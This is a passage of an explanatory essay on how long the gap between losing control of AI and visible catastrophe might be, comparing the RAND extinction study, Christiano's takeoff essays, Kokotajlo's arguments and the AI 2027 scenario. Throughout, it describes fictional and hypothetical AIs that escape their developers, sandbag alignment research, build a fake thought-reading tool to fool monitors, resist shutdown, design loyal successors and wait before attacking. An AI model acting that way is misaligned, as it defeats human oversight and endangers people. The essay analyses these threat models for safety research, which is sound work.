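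It is unclear whether the epidemic comes before or after commitment. Once the weights have escaped, Galvanic can no longer stop Sable by switching off its own computers. But governments could still close the world's large data centres, and Sable still depends on people for electricity and chips. If a general shutdown would still work when the epidemic starts, people have not yet lost control in the strict sense. Commitment then comes later, when robots can keep Sable running, and the interval is negative if the epidemic counts as the first harm. If Sable could survive a shutdown from the day it escaped, the interval is positive and covers the months of hidden growth before the first patients fall ill.

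A government would not order such a shutdown without knowing what it was fighting, and it might not know even if it found an escaped copy. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control.

The slower story is easier to believe than the 2022 version in one respect, because Sable does not need a weapon that reaches everyone at once and can rely on human industry while it builds its own. But Sable has to stay hidden under much more scrutiny. Nobody is looking for an attacker before the strike in the 2022 scenario, while in the Sable story scientists all over the world have an urgent reason to trace a strange disease. If they traced it to an AI while a shutdown would still work, the epidemic would serve as an unusually clear warning.

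### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Both stories assume that an AI could kill every human being. RAND, an American research organization best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined that assumption in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

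In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, explains their approach. The team asked only whether an AI could kill off humans, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as success. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale change to the climate).

RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The report considers an AI that a government places in the chain of command, one that deceives the people who give the orders, and one that takes control of the weapons without permission. But even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and the warheads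 could not contaminate all usable farmland. Such a war would be an enormous catastrophe, but some people would probably survive.

The team could not rule out extinction by disease. The difficulty is the last small fraction of the population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To bring 8 billion people down to 4,000, an attack would have to kill

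1 − 4,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 99.99995%

of them. People would also isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The AI would then have to find and kill the isolated groups, after most of the workers who maintained its power supply and computers had died. RAND concluded that it would need either human helpers or capable general-purpose robots even to carry out the earlier steps.

Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing less of them than the mass of plastic people make each year could make everywhere on Earth too hot to live. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), this is a true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The AI would have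 to organize chemical production on a huge scale while hiding its purpose, its actions and their effects.

RAND lists four things an AI would need if it were to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the relevant physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. He also stresses that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

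None of the three routes looks like death in one second. An epidemic needs time to spread, and the survivors would know about it while the AI was still looking for them. Producing warming gases on a large scale would take years, and monitoring stations could detect them in the air before the worst of the heat. Once released, though, the gases would last so long that the outcome could be settled well before most of the deaths, much as the loss of an ice sheet can be settled long before it melts. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours, but RAND concludes that it would not cause extinction.

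Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why a serious disaster is not enough to cause extinction. The harm has to spread, people's attempts to stop it have to fail, and then survival, adaptation and recovery have to fail as well. They ask for separate evidence at each step. Yudkowsky's one-second strike skips these steps, so the scenario depends heavily on whether the technology is possible.

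RAND's study does not settle that, because it covers dangers that people already understand, while Yudkowsky expects the AI to use something they have not thought of. RAND could not have examined a weapon that nobody has imagined. The study still puts the burden of proof on Yudkowsky, though he cannot show that such a weapon exists. The known methods are slow, visible or incomplete, and his timing requires one that is fast, hidden and complete.

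RAND also used a stricter standard than takeover requires, because an AI does not need to kill everyone to take control. Armies usually win by destroying their enemy's ability or will to resist. In May 1940 the Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered within a day of the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed roughly a thousand. An AI that had already won could take any length of time to kill the survivors, or leave them alive. The difficulty of reaching the last few thousand people therefore affects the date the catastrophe is completed much more than the date of commitment.

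### Does the case need a sudden jump?

Collier mainly objects that the book depends on a fast, sharp takeoff but barely defends the idea. By her count, the idea gets two sentences in the introduction, though it plays a major role in the Sable chapters. She also thinks the book assumes such a takeoff when it claims that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She expects people to get more than one attempt if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, because they can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

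As evidence, she cites the fairly predictable relationship between the resources used to train AI models and their performance. She also recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, whereas real systems have spent years in that range. That missed prediction counts against his forecasting record. The training trend is weaker evidence, because a smooth overall trend does not show when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

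Collier reports that Yudkowsky, replying to an earlier version of her review, said his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response on the forum LessWrong, agrees with her that details matter but calls her review disappointing.

There is a good case for Yudkowsky's reply in *AGI Ruin* that an AI first seriously considers defeating its developers when it expects to succeed, however gradually its abilities have grown. Developers can test weaker systems in staged versions of this situation, but he expects the corrections they make there to fail in a much smarter system. Developers would therefore still face a first real test even without a sudden jump in ability.

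Speed still affects how well people can prepare for that test. Suppose AI systems pass through a stage in which they are capable enough to attempt a takeover but would probably fail. If the stage lasts for k doublings of capability, each taking a time d, and developers need a time r to notice a failure, understand it and correct it, then the number of rounds of learning they get is about

N = kd / r

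Suppose a stage spans three doublings of capability and developers need two months for each round of learning. If capability doubles every four months, the stage lasts a year and developers get six rounds. If it doubles every week, the stage lasts three weeks and they do not complete one. Growth is continuous in both cases, so Yudkowsky is right that the argument does not need a literal jump. But the argument is much stronger when progress is fast compared with the time people need to learn. Collier is confident that fast, continuous progress allows several attempts, but this is true only if the stage lasts several times longer than a round of learning.

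Even six rounds help only if the lessons carry over to the system that could win. Collier points out that most people who work on the problem expect enough continuity for this. Yudkowsky and Soares do not, and she argues that this puts them in an awkward position, because they treat the strangeness of current AI models as evidence that future ones will be dangerous, yet hold that studying current models can teach us little about making future ones safe. The two claims can be consistent, since a fault in current models may persist in later systems even if its remedy stops working. But they then need to explain why faults carry over better than remedies. The explanation in *AGI Ruin* is that one simple underlying structure makes a mind competent in many areas, while no comparable structure makes it share its developers' goals. The main example is human evolution, which is a single case.

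The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar objection in a short review. He thinks the book tacitly assumes a discontinuity in AI progress, and that sudden large leaps now look unlikely. He allows that AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years. That would be very fast by ordinary standards, but researchers could study the systems along the way and use them to help with alignment. He also distinguishes imperfect goals from catastrophic ones. An AI whose goals differ slightly from what its developers wanted may prefer its current position to the risk of a failed takeover, and so never begin the hidden preparations that Sable makes.

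Some of the later argument was about confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that this pessimism was not new. In a post on April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's strategy, saying that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem.

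One reply to MacAskill lowered the standard of proof. To feel safe, a person has to be right about several things at once, and five independent claims that are each 98% likely are all true only about 90% of the time. In this view, the remaining 10% chance of ruin would be reason enough to stop. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance and that he was not disputing one. He also denied expecting everything to be fine as long as current trends continue.

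A 10% risk of extinction would justify drastic measures, so the reply is a strong argument about policy. It doesn't support the book's timing, because a person can accept the 10% and still expect years of visible trouble before extinction.

The disagreement about timing affects which policies make sense. Yudkowsky and Soares want to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas companies train leading models on tens of thousands. If the last chance to act passes unnoticed, as it might while Sable is spreading in secret, people have to stop well before they see any danger, and a limit this low follows fairly naturally. According to Collier, more mainstream AI safety organizations think that no one could implement such a rule, that it would wreck the global economy, and that supporting it means rejecting valuable work. Continuing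 that work makes sense only if weaker systems show their faults while people still have time to correct them.

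## Christiano's gradual takeoff with a sudden end

Christiano is the best-known defender of continuous takeoff, in which AI improves without sudden jumps and slightly weaker systems always come first. He expects people to live with weaker systems for years before a dangerous one exists, but he has also described how people could lose control abruptly after a long and visible build-up. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

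### The case for continuous takeoff

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano starts from the premises that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an effect. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the economy, and would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. Developers will therefore build and sell the worse versions first, and the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already changed. He thinks the gap between the two is probably years rather than months or decades.

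Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output should complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. His *Hyperbolic growth* lists past doublings, including one that ended in 1765 after about 200 years and one that ended in 1995 after about 20. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than anything on the list. If Christiano is right, people will know that something extraordinary is happening before the most dangerous systems exist.

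Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to his argument. He thinks the best reason to doubt the argument is the leap from apes to humans, which Yudkowsky had cited against Hanson. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will select AI systems for usefulness at every stage, so they should find useful intermediate versions that evolution had no reason to produce.

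### How quick a "slow" takeoff can be

People often describe a takeoff that passes Christiano's test as slow, but it could be over within a few years. A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI can do any work people do and its output triples every year. The table below applies this to an economy where human output grows by 3% a year and AI starts at just over 1% of total output.

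| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 101.4 | |
| 1 | 103.0 | 4.2 | 107.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 12.6 | 118.7 | 11% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 37.8 | 147.1 | 24% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 113.4 | 226.0 | 54% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 340.2 | 456.1 | 102% |

World output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff just passes the test. But year 1 would look like an unusually good year for the economy, and by year 5 output would be doubling annually. A government that waited for clear evidence in the growth figures might have two or three years left. If AI output quadrupled each year instead of tripling, the first one-year doubling would begin before any four-year doubling had finished. The takeoff would count as fast, although the curve would be just as smooth.

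*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled a takeoff without sudden jumps and predicted that AIs would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

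### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano thinks the history of technology mostly supports his view. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and chess programs, to find out how often technologies have improved abruptly. The researchers searched for developments that might have been abrupt, offered a bounty for suggestions, and then looked for historical data on each one.

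They measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best figure five years ago was 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention now reaches 800, the technology has made a hundred years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the new figure was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

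By this measure, 63 events produced 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust, in 12 of the 38 trends. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme recent case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as strong, which was about seven thousand years of progress at once.

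The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is more instructive for AI because no aircraft suddenly became much better. Planes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but ships held the record for crossing the ocean until planes could fly about 1,600 miles. By then, planes were already about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped by about 350 years of progress. Someone could have predicted the jump by following the range and speed of planes, but not by following the crossing record alone. An AI's ability to take control might likewise appear suddenly when steady progress crosses a threshold.

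The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it had been growing hyperbolically, with each doubling quicker than the last. This matters for AI because people disagree about which curve its progress follows.

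The figures cannot simply be applied to AI, mainly because the researchers were looking for discontinuities when they chose the trends. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that the sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large ones, so the 32% of trends with a large, robust discontinuity is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found 12 with big discontinuities. If a third of those survived closer study, the rate would be about 8%, and even that might be too high.

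Over the long periods studied, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust discontinuity in any one year, but such jumps supplied about 14% of all progress. The second figure may be more relevant to a takeoff, which would fit a great deal of progress into a few years. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no discontinuity of more than ten years. This mildly supports Christiano, but neither trend measures an AI's chance of defeating its developers, and no one has a historical series for that.

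### Society optimizes for the wrong measures

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells a two-part story set in a world where people have deployed AI widely. The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. A company can use trial and error to find out what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count votes, but it can't use this method to help Bob decide whether he should, because nobody can quickly measure whether he chose wisely. Machine learning makes people much better at the first kind of task than at the second, so society increasingly gets what it can measure.

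At first the measures are useful. Police forces use AI to reduce reported crime, and actual crime falls too. Later, suppressing complaints and hiding failures becomes the easiest way to improve the figures. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Advisers falsely convince investors who want to do good with their money that they have done so.

People notice some of this and correct the measures, which works for a while. But the systems become too complex for anyone to correct without the help of more AI, which is also pursuing something easy to measure. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that companies may automate the work of understanding each new field and applying AI to it. Today, doing that work forces people to learn how their systems operate. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.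 Eventually human reasoning no longer has much influence on where society goes.

Commitment is hard to date in this scenario because there may be no moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and AI companies' influence looks much like ordinary lobbying. Later writers have developed this idea into accounts of gradual disempowerment.

In replies to comments on the post, however, Christiano said that the decline could look quite brief to an onlooker, and that he expected AI systems to take over by force perhaps about a year after people lost the ability to steer society. If AI progress is accelerating at that point, a decline that seems slow in his account could take only a year or two.

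### A shock sets off a correlated failure

The second part adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tests a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because doing its job is a good way to be trusted with more responsibility. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thinks it very plausible that they would arise by default. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest doesn't help much if seeming honest is the best way to gain influence.

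For a long time, these systems are useful and mostly well behaved. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system resists when officials try to shut it down. People generally understand that there is a problem, but they can't tell how large it is, and solving it would be expensive. They may respond only after a clear warning, such as a medium-sized failure, which may never come if they are good at stopping small ones.

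Eventually society depends so heavily on AI that it could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system would lose its position by misbehaving while people can still recover, but once they cannot, it may gain more from the disorder than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the failure to begin with a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop behaving as intended, and the disruption puts others in unfamiliar conditions, where they fail too. Frightened people make mistakes that add to the damage. Afterwards the surviving systems are too capable for people to remove.

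| Date | In the correlated failure |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | Early failures such as the runaway company, possibly years before the shock |
| Commitment | Around the time of the shock, when people can no longer recover from a joint failure |
| First unmistakable harm | During the cascade, or slightly later if people first mistake it for an ordinary breakdown |
| Completed catastrophe | When people find that they cannot regain control from the surviving systems |

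The warning window may last years, but the interval between losing control and catastrophe is probably very short. By the strict definition, people are not yet committed before the shock if they still have enough time to reduce society's dependence on AI. That work would take a long time, so someone could argue for an earlier date of commitment.

A small calculation shows how a gradual build-up can end this way. Let each failing system cause, on average, R others to fail. For R below 1, a single failure leads to an expected total of

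1 / (1 − R)

failures. The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. At R = 1 there is no longer a finite limit in a large enough network, and one failure can spread through most of it. R might rise slowly and steadily as companies connect more of their systems, yet the worst possible accident would change from a local problem to a general collapse over a small part of that rise.

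The same formula suggests that society would see larger and larger accidents as R approached 1. Christiano's scenario depends on this warning being missing or ineffective, and he gives two reasons it might be. People may stop the smaller failures before they spread, and influence-seeking systems may hold back until recovery is impossible. The first would leave a record of contained failures that engineers could study. The second is more dangerous because a waiting system adds nothing to the accident figures.

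One commenter objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police each other. World leaders could cause chaos by all launching coups on the same day, but that doesn't make such coups likely. Another commenter replied that military commanders in early twentieth-century China did something similar, without close coordination, when many of them became warlords. The objection is strongest if each AI has about as much power as a company, since many would have to act together, and weaker if a few have as much power as countries.

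Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster. One day, generals give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same systems. The point of no return would then pass before anyone noticed, perhaps long before, and the ignored order would be the first sign of it.

### The 2021 debate about warning

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a critique of Christiano's essay and then debated him at length online. Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come before the one that takes over, but denied that they would be of much use to people, because a design that is 95% complete may have almost none of the final effect. He noted that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that a nuclear reactor in which each neutron produces 0.999 others behaves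 completely differently from one in which it produces 1.001, and that a nearly critical reactor existed only about an hour before the first critical one.

He applied the same reasoning to deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean will do nothing suspicious, because its developers would notice the other 5%. An AI that can hide everything may do what the weaker one avoided, so a slight increase in ability changes the behaviour completely. The developers might even take the weaker AI's avoidance of actions they would dislike as a sign that it was safe.

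Yudkowsky also doubted that warnings would lead to a sensible response. Christiano expected that people would already be alarmed about AI, but Yudkowsky pointed to the Covid pandemic, when governments left slow regulatory procedures in place even though case numbers rose fairly predictably. He expected regulation to limit AI's effect on the economy as well, keeping growth near its usual rate until an AI could ignore the rules.

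Christiano's reply was to ask how quickly AI's contribution would be growing when it reached the human level. If each improvement before then took about a year to double AI's impact, he saw no reason for the next doubling to take seconds. AI might make the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then do so again after six months, and again after three. If the times kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into

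6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months

Real systems would run into physical limits well before that. The example shows that the two men can nearly agree on speed while disagreeing about continuity. A year of rapid change with working predecessors is far better than no warning, but most legislatures would struggle to pass a law in that time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions they disagreed about. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would improve steadily and speed up programming a great deal before any takeover. The assistants have since improved in roughly that way, over several years and many releases. This supports his view of how useful abilities grow, but it is weaker evidence about hidden intentions, because Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with any number of useful assistants before the first AI that expects to win.

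### Losing control before the economy shows it

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) raises a different objection to Christiano's test. It argues that faster economic growth and a point of no return are both effects of more capable AI but need not happen together. They may require different abilities, and each has its own delay between the invention of the technology and its effect.

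AI could take a long time to speed up economic growth, because companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, and AI must be cheap enough to replace large numbers of workers. Gaining political or military power may require much less. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to transform the economy, but it could advise a political faction. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, faster than many new products spread. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would never show up in growth figures.

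Kokotajlo thinks an AI might not need to seize power at first. It could persuade governments to keep ignoring the fairly small number of people who want stronger safeguards, and then wait. This scenario has the same weakness as his earlier account of points of no return, since a government that has chosen to ignore a danger can still change its mind. His cases of political or military takeover avoid this problem because the AI removes the government's power to act.

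He cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. World output did not grow noticeably faster until the nineteenth century.

The figures in *Hyperbolic growth* make this precedent less convincing. In 1700, world output was in the middle of a doubling that took 200 years, and the previous doubling had taken about 600. If today's doubling time of about 20 years fell by the same proportion, the next doubling would take about seven years, with growth of around 10% a year. People would notice that now, but nobody was compiling growth figures in 1700. Kokotajlo later wrote that he took seriously an objection Christiano had raised to the precedent. Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, partly because companies could develop and release AI products much faster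 than earlier products.

Kokotajlo suggests judging takeoff speed by what the world is like just before the point of no return. He would ask whether smaller failures have already happened, whether the leading AIs differ from one another, whether people are worried, whether many projects are competitive, and whether other strange and important changes are happening. He gives an example in which these questions and the growth figures lead to different conclusions. A government uses most of its country's computing power to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to affect the economy much, but it is clever enough to neutralize its opponents. People lose control, and only afterward does growth speed up, gradually enough to pass Christiano's test.

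This argument shows that ordinary growth figures are poor evidence of safety. A government that planned to act when growth reached 10% would need some other reason to believe that this would happen while it could still act. The argument doesn't show that control will be lost first, and Kokotajlo says his examples are not conclusive.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about gradual takeoff often conflate the claims that capability grows gradually, that misbehaviour appears early, and that people lose control slowly. None of these claims implies another.

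Gradual growth in capability leads to early misbehaviour only if weaker systems already have bad goals and act on them before they are able to conceal them. Goertzel expects this early misbehaviour, while Yudkowsky expects the systems not to reveal their goals. Even if capability grows gradually, control can be lost suddenly, because society can become steadily more dependent on AI until a single shock is enough to cause the loss.

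A sudden end can also follow early misbehaviour. In Christiano's correlated failure, people see runaway companies and disobedient police systems for years, then lose control during one crisis. People can also lose control slowly without seeing anything they would recognize as a warning, as when every system improves the number its owners asked it to improve. The loss can be slow even after a very fast takeoff, if the AI still needs human workers.

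The claims do affect each other's probability, since gradual growth gives flaws in weak systems more time to appear. Early misbehaviour then gives people longer to act before commitment, if they recognize it and respond. The agent incidents of 2026 tested whether they would. But once many systems can fail together, the time between losing control and visible harm depends on how fast the failure spreads, regardless of how many years of warning came before.

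## Two stories from 2025: an AI that waits and an AI that strikes early

In Christiano's correlated failure, people have years of warning and then lose control in a single crisis. In *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, the public instead learns of the danger less than three months before people lose control. About two and a half years of growing prosperity then pass before the AI kills anyone.

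The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The story has two endings, which share the same events up to October 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust, and in the slowdown ending it pulls back. The writers wrote the race ending first because it seemed the more plausible continuation.

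AI 2027 presented 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with median forecasts somewhat later. It also described its forecast for 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and measurements from those years can now test it. The race ending is useful here because it dates nearly every step, which shows what a long interval between losing control and catastrophe would require.

### From the leaked memo to the killing

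OpenBrain's takeoff lasts about nine months. In March 2027 the company has an AI that can do the work of its best programmer faster and more cheaply, and by December it has one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The team thought AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than this.

In September the company's newest system, Agent-4, is already plotting against it. Agent-3, an older system that monitors Agent-4, finds that the new system gets better at some alignment research when random noise is added to its internal activity. This suggests that Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing that research badly. Probes of its internal activity also show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when their work gives them no reason to. Either finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they worry the alignment researchers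 enough to write an internal memo.

A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. After hearing that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, its members vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains the system a little, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 becomes more careful.

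Goertzel expected a misaligned AI to stumble like this before it could hide its goals well. In *AI 2027*, the stumble does not save anyone because the company corrects the AI's visible misbehavior without finding out whether its goal has changed.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the sole purpose of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November, and by December cabinet members and military leaders are consulting it for hours a day. According to *AI 2027*, December was "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

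Life then improves for most people. Agent-5 goes on sale to the public in 2028, the economy grows extremely fast, and displaced workers receive generous support. The United States and China give their AIs a large role in their armed forces and build zones where AI directs the construction of factories. In 2029 the two countries' AIs agree to combine their interests in a joint successor, Consensus-1. Its factories begin to take over land where people live in early 2030, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone in a biological attack.

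| Date | In the race ending |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | October 2027, when the memo becomes public; September for people inside OpenBrain |
| Commitment | The end of December 2027 |
| First unmistakable harm | The attack in mid-2030, or early 2030 if the spread of factories counts |
| Completed catastrophe | Later in 2030, when drones have killed the last survivors |

The interval is about 30 months, more than three times as long as the takeoff. *What you can do about AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, summarizes this as a loss of control in 2027 and extinction by 2030.

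Most people eventually notice that they have lost control. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they wanted to, but the AIs have done nothing hostile and people are comfortable. People learn that they are powerless several months before they learn that it will kill them, whereas observers of an ice sheet learn last whether its loss has become unavoidable.

### Whether December 2027 is the right date

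In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has no robot army in December 2027. It considers an open coup but rejects the idea because people could probably still "pull the plug". People also have more physical power because they hold the nuclear weapons. If a shutdown would still work, people have not yet reached commitment in the strict sense.

The team's short version of *AI 2027* gives a different reason for the date. Agent-5 has so much influence over the American government that officials are very unlikely to switch it off. Like Kokotajlo's earlier examples of points of no return, this reason concerns people's willingness to act. Officials lose the power to stop the AI only later, in 2028 or 2029, when robots can keep its data centres running and it directs automated weapons.

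This still differs from a government ignoring a danger through laziness or political pressure, because Agent-5 works continuously to keep officials unwilling to shut it down. It builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which passes every test and then wrongly reports that the thoughts are harmless. An official with the power to shut Agent-5 down would have no evidence that colleagues would accept. But no government is uniform enough to guarantee that this would work. The United States will hold a presidential election in November 2028, well inside the interval, and a candidate who distrusted the AI could win, so the story needs Agent-5 to manage that risk too.

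MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's view, agrees with most of the scenario but expects the loss of control later, mostly in 2028. It calls the difference hardly worth arguing about. The difference is small for a forecast of extinction, but it matters more for the interval between losing control and catastrophe. Moving the loss of control to the end of 2028 cuts that interval from 30 months to 18 and gives people another year to act on the October warning.

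### Why Agent-5 waits

Agent-5 could gain a little time by attacking early, but it could lose everything if the attack failed. *AI 2027* points out that its ambitions extend far into space, so by starting a few years later it would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach. Suppose it would lose one thousandth. An AI that is already likely to win should then wait if waiting raises its chance of winning by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

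Waiting usually carries the risks of discovery and replacement, which could outweigh such a gain, but Agent-5 has removed most of that risk before the interval begins. The older systems that watch it are either far less able or on its side, and it helped design the monitoring. If it designs its successor, it cannot be replaced by a system with different goals. Agent-4 also waited. It did not try to escape from its data centre, because by staying it could expect more responsibility and a chance to build the next system.

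Delay also makes people less suspicious. Safety researchers predict disasters that do not happen, and by 2028 people ridicule them. People trust the AI more with each week that passes without a disaster, although a misaligned AI that was waiting to act would cause no disasters either.

Consensus-1 waits "unusually long" by human standards because more power still improves its chances. It stops waiting when space runs short and people get in the way of its factories.

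The AI therefore chooses to delay and can attack at any time, whereas the delay in an ice sheet comes from physics. If people in 2029 had found proof of the plan and tried to act on it, they might only have made the AI attack sooner.

### The AI has to replace human workers first

Agent-5 also needs to keep people alive because in 2027 it cannot run without human workers, the obstacle AI Impacts and RAND had pointed out. It spends most of the interval removing that dependence.

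In 2028 workers move to the new industrial zones for high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The robot economy would take about a year to double on its own, but trade shortens this because the AI can buy materials and machines that people have already made.

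*AI 2027* supports the doubling time with comparisons. The fastest-growing countries have sometimes doubled their economies in less than ten years. A car factory today produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Some plants and insects double in weeks, so physics allows much faster growth than any economy has achieved. The scenario also cites the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft.

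The comparison closest to one year, the car factory, is weak because a car factory makes cars rather than more car factories, and it relies on other companies for steel, glass, chips and machine tools. A robot economy would also have to reproduce those suppliers and their mines. Living things copy themselves completely, but nobody has built a machine that does. The team says all of this is hard to predict and compares the task to asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a car factory could make its own weight in cars.

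The story's own numbers are also difficult to reconcile. If production starts at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, the number built by mid-2030 is about

(12 / ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 32 million

If production doubles every six months, the total is about 61 million robots, compared with roughly 3.5 billion human workers worldwide. Tens of millions might still be enough to keep the AI running, because robots can work day and night and the AI no longer has to feed or clothe anyone. But it is hard to see how they could fill the industrial zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, as they do in the story. That would take a doubling time well below a year, or machines far more productive than ordinary robots.

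Slower growth in the robot economy would lengthen the interval, because the AI has to wait until it can do without people. If that takes five doublings, the wait is about two and a half years when each doubling takes six months, and about ten years when each takes two years. A faster takeoff would not shorten the wait much once growth is limited by the supply of materials and the time it takes to build things. The AI might skip part of the wait if it could force or trick some people into working for it after an attack, but it would then depend on workers with good reason to sabotage it.

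### An AI that does not wait

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a much faster story in February 2025, *How AI takeover might happen in 2 years*. He describes it as a nightmare he finds plausible but does not predict. An AI called U3 gains control of its developer's computers and copies itself to computers outside the company. It then provokes a war between the United States and China and attacks the weakened population with biological weapons, leaving few people alive.

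As the title indicates, the story takes only about two years to get from the AI systems of early 2025 to a takeover. The AIs in *AI 2027* wait longer than that after they have won. The AI's development, its preparations, and any interval between commitment and visible harm all have to fit inside those two years.

Both AIs have to overcome governments' power to order a shutdown. Agent-5 does this slowly, by becoming an adviser that officials trust. A war can disable governments much faster, and it gives people an explanation for the damage that doesn't involve AI. Delay is also riskier for an AI with copies hidden on other people's computers than for one that officials willingly use, because a single discovery could expose the hidden AI. But an AI that acts sooner has had less time to build machines that can replace human workers, and it has to win a fight whose course it cannot fully predict.

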